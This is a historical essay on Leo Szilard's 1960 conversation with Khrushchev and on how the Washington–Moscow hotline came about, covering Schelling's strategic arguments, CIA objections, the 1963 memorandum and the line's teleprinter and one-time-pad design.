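# Szilard's 1960 meeting with Khrushchev and the Washington–Moscow hotline

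## Szilard's approach to Khrushchev and their meeting in October 1960

On 5 October 1960 Leo Szilard talked with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for about two hours. Szilard was a 62-year-old physicist who held no government office and was being treated for cancer in a New York hospital. They discussed, among other subjects, a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin, which might help the two governments avoid a nuclear war that neither wanted. Others, including the economist Thomas Schelling, also proposed such a line. Washington and Moscow agreed to build a direct link, known as the hotline, on 20 June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

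Szilard grew up in Budapest and left Germany when Hitler took power in 1933. He conceived the nuclear chain reaction in London that autumn. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In 1945, after working on the American bomb, he tried to prevent its use on Japan. The historian Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, describes him in his last two decades as "a kind of one-man lobby for peace". He lived in hotels, gave unsolicited advice, and believed that scientists reason better about politics than politicians do.

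The telephone line was meant to prevent accidental war, which neither side intends and which starts from a technical fault, an unauthorised act or a misread signal. Szilard had worried about this since before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1947 he warned that if relations kept worsening, peace would soon be at the mercy of "some Yugoslav general in the Balkans or some American admiral", who might cause a fatal incident on purpose or by bungling. His satire *The Voice of the Dolphins*, parts of which he wrote in the hospital, opens with the same worry. Its narrator looks back on several narrow escapes from atomic war between 1960 and 1985 and credits luck more than statesmanship (PIR Center edition, 2022).

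In 1960 the two leaders had no direct way to sort out such an incident. Messages between them normally went through an embassy. Clerks had to encipher each message before it went out by cable or radio, and other clerks had to decipher it before translators and diplomats could work on it, so the process took hours. Miller (2020), writing for Nagasaki University's research centre on nuclear weapons, accepts that ambiguity sometimes helps to defuse a crisis, but argues that slow or unclear messages could be disastrous once leaders start to lose control of events.

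### How a private citizen reached the Soviet leader

Szilard practised private diplomacy, in which people who hold no government office and cannot commit their government discuss matters of state. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids American citizens to negotiate without authority with a foreign government that is in a dispute with the United States. The act was an obstacle when Szilard first tried to reach a Soviet leader.

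That attempt was a letter to Stalin in the autumn of 1947. In *To Stalin*, Szilard urged him to speak to the American people by radio, perhaps once a month, and to invite the American president to address the Russian people as often. Stalin was to use his speeches to lay out a complete postwar settlement. Szilard illustrated the value of moving first with a story from a former classmate who had been an Austrian lieutenant in the First World War. The classmate's patrol, which had heard only rumours of an armistice, came face to face with a Russian patrol. Both officers reached for their guns and froze, until the Russian smiled and saluted. The classmate told Szilard that he still regretted not having saluted first.

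Szilard wanted to send his letter to Stalin privately, through a prominent person whom Stalin knew. On 25 October 1947 he wrote to the US Attorney General, enclosed the text and pointed out that it touched on no specific dispute, so the Logan Act might not apply. In case it did, he asked for the government's permission. He did not get it, and published the letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* instead. He had lost the private channel because of his caution about the law, and Stalin could easily ignore an open letter from a foreign physicist. Szilard also complained in the letter that Americans and Russians who did not have to represent their governments had no way to exchange ideas, a concern that guided much of what he did afterwards.

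The Pugwash conferences gave him one. These meetings on nuclear danger have brought together scientists from East and West since July 1957, when the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first one at Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Within weeks Szilard was asking for opinions on a further series of meetings. He sent his *Memorandum based on a meeting held on the initiative of Bertrand Russell* (1957) to Senator Hubert Humphrey, future secretary of state Dean Rusk and Alexander Topchiev, a leading official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, among others. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to turn Pugwash into a public campaign. Szilard persuaded the meeting that the talks were worth having only if they stayed off the record. His biographer William Lanouette tells the story in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), and heard it from Joseph Rotblat,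 who later led the conferences.

Szilard found even Pugwash too large and formal and, Bernstein reports, thought that only smaller, informal meetings could be truly productive. In June 1958 the Soviet Academy agreed to host one in Moscow from 28 July. He met more reluctance on the American side. The University of Chicago, his employer, offered to handle a $5,000 grant for the trip but would not lend its name, because a vice president feared that Soviet propagandists would use it. Szilard later complained that the State Department had stopped a project of this sort after the Soviet Academy had accepted it.

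In a June 1958 letter to Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin*, Szilard answered the charge that he always presented the Soviet leaders as reasonable and America as in the wrong. He wrote that he did not believe this was true. In civilised company, he explained, a person takes the blame on himself and credits the other with virtues "both real and imaginary", and he wanted to bring that courtesy into talks between Americans and Russians.

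Szilard's correspondence with Khrushchev began in September 1959, when, Bernstein writes, he sent the premier an advance copy of his essay "How to live with the bomb and survive". In it, Szilard sketched rules by which the two powers could live with a nuclear stalemate, including rules for a limited nuclear war fought against evacuated cities. Bernstein objects that Szilard assumed that leaders would not panic, accidents would not happen and communications would not fail. A hotline, which Szilard would soon propose, is useful when one of those assumptions proves wrong.

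In the summer of 1960 Szilard wrote to Khrushchev again, this time asking him to support informal meetings on world security, mostly between scientists. Khrushchev replied, and Topchiev followed up for the Academy. Khrushchev was due in New York that autumn for the United Nations General Assembly, and Szilard invited him to call, giving him the telephone and room numbers at Memorial Hospital. Szilard wrote that he had given some thought to "what it would take to avoid war between America and Russia".

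In September 1960 Szilard told Rabinowitch that he was ready to explain the plan for informal talks to the advisers of both presidential candidates, John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. On 9 September he met William Foster, a vice president of the Olin Mathieson chemical company and an adviser to Nixon, and gave him copies of his correspondence with Moscow. A week later Foster wrote that he had reported to Nixon. Foster thought such conferences could be useful if the small American group was chosen wisely. Nixon was the sitting vice president, so a senior member of the government knew of Szilard's dealings with Khrushchev nearly three weeks before Szilard and Khrushchev met. Szilard still had no authority to negotiate, but it would have been hard to accuse him of hiding his dealings from the government.

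### The conversation of 5 October

Khrushchev accepted the invitation to talk, and Szilard left the hospital to meet him. The Soviet side had set aside fifteen minutes, but Szilard (1963) recalled in *Something Must Be Done* that the conversation lasted more than two hours.

Relations between the two governments were poor. In May the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit, where Khrushchev had hoped for progress on Berlin, had collapsed. Szilard began by saying that whichever candidate won in November, the United States would try again to reach an understanding on stopping the arms race. Khrushchev answered, "in all seriousness" as Szilard remembered it, that he believed this too.

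Szilard's 1963 account does not give the full order of the topics that followed. Bernstein, working from Szilard's notes of the talk, describes a friendly conversation that moved between jokes and policy. Szilard gave Khrushchev a Schick injector razor, showed him how to change the blades and promised to send more as long as there was no war. Khrushchev replied that if war broke out, no one would have time to shave. Szilard also teased him for publicly discussing only his disagreements with the American candidates.

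One typical Szilard proposal was for a group of prominent Americans to write a book on the arms race, send Khrushchev the draft and publish it once he had commented. The two men also discussed regional police forces under international control, ways to settle the conflict over Berlin, further private talks between Americans and Russians, and the direct line. Szilard also told Khrushchev about *The Voice of the Dolphins* and later gave him a copy.

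Szilard most valued their exchange about inspection. Each side feared that the other would cheat on a disarmament treaty, and the usual answer was to admit foreign inspectors. Szilard told Khrushchev that even an unlimited number of inspectors might fail to find equipment the Soviet government wanted to hide. He asked whether the Soviet Union would instead create conditions in which its own citizens could report violations to an international authority. Szilard found Khrushchev's reply very reassuring and thought it went beyond anything Soviet officials had yet conceded.

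Szilard believed this was because he had first described a disarmed world that would solve some of Russia's problems, and only then asked what Russia would give in return. He thought the Russians would willingly accept inspection if they got something they really needed. But Szilard had nothing to offer Khrushchev in exchange for a commitment, and Khrushchev promised less than Szilard's enthusiasm suggests. According to the Soviet transcript, as Szilard reported it, the Soviet government "would give serious consideration to the possibility" of creating such conditions.

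### What the sources support about the telephone line

The evidence about the direct line is much thinner. Bernstein lists "a plan for a Soviet-American hot line" last among the topics, but his account of the meeting doesn't report what Szilard said about it or how Khrushchev answered. Lanouette makes a stronger claim in *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, writing that Szilard "gained the Soviet leader's assent" to a line that would help prevent accidental nuclear war. He cites four pages of his own biography of Szilard, *Genius in the Shadows* (1992), as support.

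Later accounts differ on which of the two versions they give. The public broadcaster KPBS (2023) repeated that Szilard had won Khrushchev's assent, but in an announcement for an event at which Lanouette was a speaker, so it is hardly independent evidence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard* more cautiously credits him with proposing a link that the governments later built.

Szilard's own emphasis also gives some reason for caution. *Something Must Be Done*, which he drafted in February and March 1963, only months before the two governments signed their agreement, develops the parts of the conversation about Berlin, inspection and keeping the peace in a disarmed world. Foster's letters from the weeks after the meeting focus on talks between scientists. This doesn't cast doubt on the proposal itself, which Bernstein found in the notes, but it suggests that neither Szilard nor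 his first American listener saw the telephone as the main result of the meeting.

Szilard's memorandum of the conversation was published in *Toward a Livable World* (1987), a collection of his papers on arms control edited by Helen Hawkins, Allen Greb and his widow, Gertrud Weiss Szilard. It is one participant's account, and there is no comparable record from the American government. The State Department's *September–October 1960*, a chapter of its published documents on Khrushchev's visit, contains a telegram from the Moscow embassy and an internal memorandum, neither of which has Szilard's name in its title.

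A Soviet record almost certainly existed. Khrushchev's staff wrote up his talks with foreign visitors who held no power, as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with Prominent Political Figure of Japan* (1960) shows for a meeting five weeks earlier. When Szilard reached Moscow that winter, he learned that colleagues at the Soviet Academy had, or had at least seen, a detailed transcript of his own conversation. But Szilard is the source for that transcript's existence. Until someone publishes it, his account is the only evidence of what Khrushchev said about the telephone, and "assent" may mean anything from a firm yes to polite interest.

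Even a firm yes would have settled only half the matter. A line needs two ends, and Szilard could not speak for Washington.

### What came of the meeting

Szilard therefore tried to pass the news to whoever would govern next. On 11 October, six days after seeing Khrushchev, he described the conversation to Foster. Foster took his account to Nixon's chief of staff, along with a memorandum Szilard had written to prepare for the meeting. He neither requested nor received a commitment. On 16 October Szilard wrote to Nixon through Foster to request an interview after the election.

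Nixon's office answered on 1 November that the vice president would want to see Szilard and that someone would try to arrange it. Szilard suggested that they telephone his hospital extension and leave no message if he failed to answer, because the staff did not deliver messages reliably. After Nixon lost the election, a secretary called to say that Nixon would not be back in Washington before Szilard left for Russia. She suggested that Szilard get in touch on his return, when Nixon would be out of office or nearly so.

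Szilard had less standing with Kennedy's side, which won the election. In April 1960 he had advised Kennedy to give $10,000 to his rival Hubert Humphrey's campaign, which had run out of money, and to let the story leak. Kennedy replied with a polite note. Szilard's better connection was Jerome Wiesner, an engineer from the Pugwash circle who was helping to plan the informal talks with the Russians and who became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961.

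In late November Szilard checked out of the hospital after more than a year, took a taxi to the airport and flew to Moscow for the sixth Pugwash conference. His wife Gertrud, who was also his doctor, went with him. He stayed for about a month after the conference because he thought he could find out what his Russian colleagues really believed only by talking to them in private. The meeting with Khrushchev had its clearest effect in these conversations. Few people in the Soviet Union would go beyond the official position, but Khrushchev's remarks on inspection were now on record, and Szilard found that this made the subject much easier to discuss with Soviet scientists.

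Szilard had one of these conversations over tea with Yevgeny Fedorov, a senior official of the Academy. Fedorov pointed to Moscow's housing shortage and said that the Soviet Union wanted general disarmament so it could pay for housing at home and dams abroad. Szilard told the Russians that Kennedy's administration would make a serious effort but might need six months or more to settle in.

Szilard moved to Washington in February 1961 and set up in the lobby of the Dupont Plaza Hotel. He had access to people there, but his influence on the administration was, in Bernstein's word, "minimal". Friends in the capital hoped he would say that Moscow would accept a reasonable treaty to end nuclear tests, but he had to tell them he doubted it. Within months he was publicly attacking the administration for supporting the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

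The private talks continued, but Szilard still faced a problem that had troubled him since 1947. He needed the government to tolerate the talks without taking them over. At the Moscow conference Donald Brennan, an American arms-control specialist, had proposed a joint study by private American and Soviet experts, and the Soviet Academy later accepted. By April 1962 Foster was director of the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was reluctant to endorse the plan. In a memorandum, Szilard asked him neither to endorse nor to block it, because the project would lose its private character if it had official approval. He was less strict about the Soviet side, writing in the same memorandum that he was satisfied the Russians would speak their minds if their government instructed them to.

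Szilard's last effort of this kind was the "Angels" project of 1962–63, a plan for informal talks between Americans and Russians who advised their governments and who were, in his phrase, "on the side of the angels." Khrushchev was again willing, but the Kennedy administration withheld its support, and the project lapsed.

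## Others who proposed a direct line, and why governments hesitated until 1962

When Szilard met Khrushchev and proposed a direct line, others already supported the idea, including a Harvard economist and the editor of a Sunday newspaper magazine. The table lists the people and governments usually credited with it. The only evidence for several of the early entries is accounts written decades later.

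| Date | Who | Proposal and audience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Soviet government | A direct line, in public | Later accounts, probably mistaken |
| 1957–61 | Gerard Smith, State Department | Direct links between the capitals, within the government | Later accounts |
| 1958 | Thomas Schelling | A direct line, audience unclear | Later accounts, doubtful |
| 1960 | Jess Gorkin, *Parade* magazine | A telephone line, in an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev | The letter, as later accounts quote it |
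| September 1960 | Schelling | Ways to explain accidents and negotiate quickly, to readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | His essay |
| October 1960 | Szilard | A direct line, to Khrushchev | His notes of the talk |
| Early 1961 | Schelling | The lack of a secure link, as head of a government committee | Later accounts |
| 18 April 1962 | US government | Rapid communications between heads of government, at the Geneva disarmament talks | Treaty history |
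| 16 July 1962 | Soviet government | Improved communications, as part of full disarmament, at the same talks | Treaty history |

### The claims from the 1950s

*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history on the website Electrospaces, says the Soviets first publicly suggested a direct line in 1954. Watt's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (2023) also says they proposed better communications nearly a decade before the agreement. Both probably misread the same event. The official American account of the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, says the Soviet Union proposed "specific safeguards against surprise attack" in 1954 and expressed concern about accidental war. Such safeguards could be observation posts or advance notice of troop movements. The account does not connect the 1954 proposal with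 a line between the leaders.

It is hard to establish who proposed a direct line in 1958. Miller writes that someone raised the idea unsuccessfully as early as that year, but doesn't name the person. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* names Schelling. Two other events of 1958 may have helped people remember the date. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss surprise attack but reached no conclusive result, and that year also saw the publication of *Red Alert*, a novel in which the two leaders have a direct telephone line.

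According to later accounts, Gerard Smith proposed direct links while he ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, and colleagues in the department, the military and the Kremlin caused the delay. This is plausible but thinly documented. The Eisenhower Library's *Gerard C. Smith Series*, a guide to 1,600 pages of his memoranda and notes from November 1957 to January 1961, confirms that he held the post and worked on nuclear strategy and arms control. A dated memorandum on the link would confirm that he proposed it.

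Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*, campaigned publicly for a direct line. In 1960 he published a letter to President Eisenhower and Khrushchev that ended, "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" By later accounts he also pressed the idea on Kennedy and Nixon during that year's election campaign and cornered Khrushchev on one of his American visits. If so, Szilard may not have been the first American to suggest it to him. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022) names Gorkin and Schelling, who worked out why a direct line might prevent a war, as advocates from before the missile crisis.

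### Schelling and the fear of being struck first

Schelling turned from economics to nuclear strategy in the late 1950s, when false alarms had become a serious worry. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) describes how the worry arose. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew America's nuclear bombers, feared losing them on the ground. In October 1957 its commander was already putting up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert. Bombers on such short notice would take off on false alarms too, so SAC had crews fly to a set point and continue only if they received a further order.

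When the commander explained this procedure to the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake the flights for a real attack and launch their own weapons. That month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told reporters that two bomber fleets, each launched because of an alarm, might meet over the Arctic, and that each would take the other as proof that an attack had begun.

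Schelling turned this fear into a model in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). Two adversaries would both prefer to avoid war, but each believes that if war comes, it is better to strike first. Each also knows that the other believes this, so fear on one side increases fear on the other. Schelling called deterrence stable if it could withstand an alarm or an accident. Wilson argues that Schelling took this idea from the Keynesian models of the national economy he had built in the 1940s, not from game theory, which is usually credited. Applied to a crisis, the idea is known as crisis stability, the degree to which neither side gains by striking first out of fear of being struck.

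Schelling (1960) brought the argument to readers of the *Bulletin* in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a month before Szilard met Khrushchev. He complained that novelists had explained more fully than analysts how an accidental war might start. In Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, an American general who thinks war is inevitable tries to force his country to begin it. Schelling wrote that the plot "exceeds in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start", and he singled out the climax, in which the American and Soviet governments bargain at the last minute. He bought forty copies of the novel and sent them to colleagues.

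The essay's central distinction is between accidents and decisions. A stray bomb or a meteor on a radar screen leads to war only if a leader sees it and decides that striking is safer than waiting. The threat of retaliation may not restrain him, because he thinks an attack is coming anyway. If the other side's forces are well suited to a first strike, he has even more reason to hurry.

### An illustration with numbers

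In an invented example, a leader rates his loss at 100 if he is struck first, 60 if he strikes first and 0 if there is peace. If he believes the other side will attack with probability *p*, his expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, while his loss from striking is 60 whatever the other side intended. He therefore strikes when *p* exceeds 0.6. If a false alarm raises *p* to 0.7, his expected loss from waiting is 70, so he strikes even though he would still prefer peace.

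Now suppose that a message arrives before he gives the order. Its effect depends on how likely an attacker would be to send it. If an attacker would be half as likely to send it as a peaceful government, Bayes' rule gives the leader's new belief:

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54

Waiting now has an expected loss of about 54, less than the loss from striking, so the leader holds back. If an attacker would be just as likely to send the message, the leader's belief stays at 0.7 and he strikes as before.

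A promise of peaceful intentions therefore does little good, since an attacker would make it too. A direct line helps most when it carries claims that the other side can check, such as the position and course of a stray bomber. Even a useful message may fail if the alarm is serious enough. If the alarm had raised the leader's belief in an attack to 0.9, the message in the example would have lowered it only to about 0.82.

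Talking can help here because both leaders prefer peace to a war they start themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, which many strategists used to model the nuclear standoff, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so reassurance is useless. Wilson points out that war would be almost inevitable if this model were right, and that Schelling did not think it was inevitable.

Schelling's preferred remedy was to protect the weapons. If submarines and hardened silos reduce the harm of being struck first from 100 to 80, the leader in the example strikes only when his belief exceeds 0.75, so the false alarm no longer leads him to strike, even without a message. A government whose weapons can survive an attack has time to find out what happened, and its adversary, knowing this, has less reason to panic. For the same reason, Schelling was willing to defend keeping some bombers constantly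 in the air, even if this made accidents more likely.

### What Schelling wanted the two governments to arrange

Schelling's essay also proposed several kinds of cooperation with the Russians. After an accident, one government could tell the other what had happened, show that it understood the event to be an accident, and ask the other to wait. If both had gone on high alert, neither would want to stand down first, so they would need "facilities for quick negotiation" of a timetable for standing down together. Schelling wanted observers on call who could look at whatever the host country chose to show them and report home, giving their own government evidence that a leader's word over the telephone could not provide.

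Exchanging information with Moscow already had some official support. Schelling cited a speech of 18 February 1960 in which Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested using observers in a major crisis and sharing information about events in outer space. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control broadly enough to include such arrangements. It covered any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for, even if nobody gave up any weapons.

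Early in 1961 Schelling, by then advising the Kennedy administration, chaired a government committee that studied how a war might begin through an accident, a miscalculation or a surprise attack. He was amazed to discover that no secure direct link connected the White House with the Kremlin. A nuclear explosion would knock out the commercial telephone and telegraph lines, and the two governments might then be unable to agree to stop a war. Schelling supposed that everybody had assumed somebody else had set up a secure link.

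Schelling's surprise makes it harder to believe that he had formally proposed a hotline in 1958, though he had thought about communication by then. In a March 1957 essay on limited war, which Miller quotes, he called keeping channels open "one obvious point". Miller calls him the father of the hotline idea, but the surviving evidence supports a more modest claim, that he gave the idea its best argument and was well placed to press it inside the government.

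### Objections in Washington

The Central Intelligence Agency considered a telephone link that spring. Its analysts drafted *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) on 17 April, and its Board of National Estimates issued a final version at about the same time. Neither version names the person who made the proposal.

The draft reached much the same conclusion as the numerical example. Asking Khrushchev whether he was attacking would be useless, because his word "would be no assurance". Each leader would heavily discount general promises of peace, since an attacker would be expected to make them too. The analysts thought a warning about a stray missile or bomber would be more believable, because an attacker would be very unlikely to start with a single weapon and then announce it.

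They also suggested that the president could tell Khrushchev that he was putting SAC's bombers in the air, and why. Khrushchev might then call off an attack if he had ordered one. If he had not, he would probably see the American alert as defensive and could put his own forces on alert instead of striking. The final version of the CIA memorandum expressed more doubt about messages explaining an alert, because a government could use them to deceive, but it said they might sometimes buy time for diplomacy.

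Time was the main practical objection. A leader might be away from his capital, and the call would need interpreters and protection from eavesdroppers. According to the draft, a leader in the missile age also often could not explain at once what his own forces had done. Missiles had also made the plot of *Red Alert*, which depended on bombers, less plausible. Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005) recounts how the director Stanley Kubrick and the book's author, whose real name was Peter George, spent an afternoon and evening with Schelling, Halperin and another strategist trying to adapt the story for the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

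The CIA's political objections were more serious. Governments in a crisis often hide how far they are willing to go, and a direct line would let one leader demand answers that the other did not want to give. Khrushchev might call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union. The analysts also expected the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer and the French president Charles de Gaulle to resent a private channel between the superpowers, and the Chinese to distrust it. The draft suggested that consulting NATO first could prevent most of the trouble with allies, but the final version left this out, which made the problem look harder to solve than the analysts had first thought.

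The other American objections are less well documented. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, military officers and diplomats reportedly disliked the thought of a president talking to the Russians behind their backs. Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev* reports that in July 1962 a State Department official objected on technical grounds that anybody could listen to a telephone call, whereas the department could send cables in code. The department did not have a direct line even to its own embassy in Moscow. The risk of eavesdropping was a good argument against a telephone, but a direct line for coded written messages would have addressed it. Whatever the equipment, a leader could still use the line to bluff or apply pressure.

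### Moscow's conditions and Kennedy's answer

The CIA had expected Khrushchev to favour a link, partly for the prestige it would bring him, but the Soviet draft disarmament treaty of March 1962 contained nothing on accidental war. On 18 April the United States presented its own draft at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN secretary-general. Watt describes this as a separate treaty on communications, but according to FAS it was one provision of the American draft treaty. The Soviet Union proposed similar communications on 16 July, but only as part of its programme for complete disarmament, which was unattainable.

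A week later, on 23 July, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he was making progress toward a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. Kennedy replied that he had not done that and that the problem at present was a difference of viewpoint, not communications (Kennedy, 1962, *The President's News Conference*). The official transcript quotes him as saying, "We understand each other, but we differ." Realtime1960s gives the ending as "If we could understand each other, it would be different", which nearly reverses the meaning. The transcript's wording fits the rest of his answer better.

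Kennedy was right about the dispute then in the news. The reporter's question followed one about Berlin, where the two governments knew they wanted incompatible things. A message can change a leader's belief about whether an attack is coming, but it can't make him content with a settlement he opposes. Kennedy could also explain his position through ambassadors. He told reporters that he hoped to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, periodically, and that Khrushchev was seeing the American ambassador fairly often.

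But governments that understand each other's aims in Berlin can still misread a bomber on radar, and periodic meetings with an ambassador don't help a leader who has minutes to decide. Moments later, Kennedy said that the century's history showed the dangers of governments "getting out of touch with each other". The reporter had asked about emergencies, and Kennedy's negotiators in Geneva had been calling for faster communications since April.

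## The missile crisis, the 1963 agreement and the line in use

In July 1962 Kennedy told reporters that communications were not the problem between him and Khrushchev. Three months later an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and the two leaders had to settle the crisis through the slow channels they already had.

Accounts of the crisis give different figures for the delays because the figures measure different things. An official message typically took about six hours to deliver. Time magazine reported in April 1963 that some exchanges between the Kremlin and the White House had taken as long as seven hours. The largest figure, nearly twelve hours, is how long Washington took to receive and decode the 3,000-word letter in which Khrushchev first offered a settlement. If Time meant seven hours as the maximum, its figure was too low.

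Before the White House had replied, a second, tougher letter arrived from Khrushchev, who now also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters and, as Miller recounts, had to base decisions on guesses about Moscow's intentions. Both sides turned to faster unofficial channels, such as television correspondents, and the leaders sent each other messages through the news media.

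A direct line would have solved part of this problem. Kennedy might have answered the first letter before Khrushchev sent the second. He could also have asked at once which terms Khrushchev meant, though the CIA's analysts had warned in 1961 that a leader might not want to answer such a question. Khrushchev had sent the missiles on purpose, so the crisis had not begun with a misunderstanding. But the delays were dangerous because ships, aircraft and missile crews kept moving while the letters were on their way, and an incident among them could have started a war that neither leader wanted.

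American officials were working on communications before the crisis made the work urgent. On 21 July 1962, two days before Kennedy's answer to the reporter, the White House issued *NSAM # 175* (LBJ Presidential Library, 1962), a directive on a plan by the Defense and State Departments for communication between national leaders. The copy that the CIA circulated three days later, *DOD-State Concept for Communication Between National Leaders* (1962), refers to a possible proposal for better links between the American and Soviet leaders.

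### From a working paper to a signed agreement

On 12 December 1962 the American delegation gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a working paper titled *Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication*. Its reasoning, close to Schelling's, was that in a crisis a government may mistake an accident for an attack and respond too quickly to a sudden, unexplained change.

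Earlier that year, both governments had included faster communications in draft treaties on complete disarmament, which neither expected to sign soon. The Americans now offered new terms, proposing a link between capitals and several other measures, which governments could adopt "either as a group or separately".

According to the official American history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963), the delegation did not want to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link. It suggested reserving the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation, so that other uses would not make it less effective. Because this was only a suggestion, it could not have stopped Khrushchev from calling about every American reconnaissance flight, which the CIA had feared he would do.

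The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted on 5 April 1963. According to Miller, this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. Miller relies on the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the American delegation's instructions at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Willrich was in a position to know that Washington was surprised, but his explanation of the Soviet decision is an American official's inference.

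Tsarapkin and the American delegate, Charles Stelle, began private talks on 9 April. The N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest* reported that the British government had hinted it would like to join them. American officials were unenthusiastic because France would then want the same privilege, and the hot line might grow into a "hot network" and lose much of its value.

In its 1964 election platform, the Republican Party complained that the Kennedy administration had given a "sworn enemy" a hot line before any "proven friend". This was a weak objection to the line's purpose, because allies are much less likely to mistake each other's accidents for attacks. But other governments did want equal treatment, and Moscow set up separate lines with Paris in 1966 and London in 1967.

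Kennedy himself argued for the link in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, saying it would help each side avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions" in a crisis. Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the memorandum on 20 June. In a statement that day, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped for broader agreements.

The memorandum requires each government only to keep its own end of the link working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. It does not require either government to send messages, answer them or be truthful in them.

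### Teleprinters instead of a telephone

Szilard and Gorkin had wanted a telephone, but the governments installed teleprinters, which print messages typed at the other end of a circuit. Time reported that Kennedy preferred them because he feared that a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war. Writing also gave a leader time to consult his advisers and spared interpreters from working during a live argument. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, so each side chose its exact words, and the other side's translators could go back to the original if a phrase looked odd.

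The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and could carry messages in both directions at once. Operators used a radio circuit through Tangier to coordinate their work, and could switch messages to it if the cable failed. They needed this backup when a bulldozer driver cut the cable near Copenhagen and when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

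Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters and a year's supply of spare parts, free of charge. The Soviet Union paid the rent for the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid it from Washington to London, and they shared the cost of the section between Helsinki and London.

The two governments encrypted the messages with a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a random tape at least as long as the message. In teleprinter code, each character is a string of five binary digits. The cipher machine compared these with the next five digits on the tape and sent 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. If the character was 10110 and the tape had 01101, the machine sent 11011. The receiving machine repeated the comparison with an identical tape to recover 10110.

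Operators used each stretch of tape only once. An eavesdropper who picked up 11011 learned nothing about the character sent, because every possible character could have produced it, each with a different and equally likely stretch of tape. The cipher addressed the State Department's worry about eavesdroppers and suited two governments that distrusted each other, since the principle was well known and neither had to reveal its secret ciphers. Each government prepared the tapes for its outgoing messages and passed them to the other's embassy in its capital.

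The line went into operation on 30 August 1963, though some later accounts give the wrong date. Crypto Museum gives 13 July, the day the American teleprinters left for Moscow. The Soviet machines did not reach Washington until 20 August, and Realtime1960s' *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running* reports successful tests on 26 August.

The first American message was the typist's sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog, which uses every letter of the alphabet. A Soviet diplomat later asked the Secretary of State what it meant. Operators kept testing the line every hour. The Americans transmitted in even hours and the Soviets in odd ones. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets sent Chekhov.

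The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) gives figures for the line's speed. Once the president had approved an urgent message of two or three sentences, the Pentagon could transmit it to Moscow within five minutes. An officer first had to check with the White House that the text was authentic. Translating an official message from Moscow had taken about ten minutes. If the Soviet side worked at the same speed, a question and its answer would take about half an hour, not counting any time for deliberation.

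That was a large improvement on 1962. But an intercontinental missile also needs only about half an hour to reach its target, so the line was much better suited to a crisis that developed over hours or days than to a sudden radar alarm.

### Szilard's share in the result

The publisher of *Toward a Livable World*, the papers collected by Hawkins, Greb and Szilard, lists the hotline among Szilard's proposals, as his biographers do. General histories of the line usually name Schelling, Gorkin and Smith instead. Much of this disagreement disappears if credit for proposing the idea first is separated from credit for persuading a leader to support it and credit for getting governments to act on it.

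Szilard was probably not the first to propose a direct link. Schelling had already published a similar idea, and Gorkin and Smith had asked for such a link, if the dates in later accounts are right. Unlike them, Szilard raised it in a long private conversation with Khrushchev, one of the two men who could decide, though Gorkin may have reached Khrushchev before him.

Khrushchev's later conduct gives little sign that Szilard had persuaded him. Seventeen months after their talk, the Soviet draft disarmament treaty still left out a Washington–Moscow link, and his government did not accept one separately from complete disarmament until April 1963. Khrushchev may have liked the idea in 1960 but withheld his agreement as a bargaining chip. If so, something must later have made him willing to accept the link without complete disarmament, and the missile crisis is the most obvious explanation. In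 April 1961 the CIA said only that he would "probably favor" a telephone link, and did not mention Szilard. If Szilard's account of Khrushchev's views on the line had reached the analysts, they apparently made no use of it.

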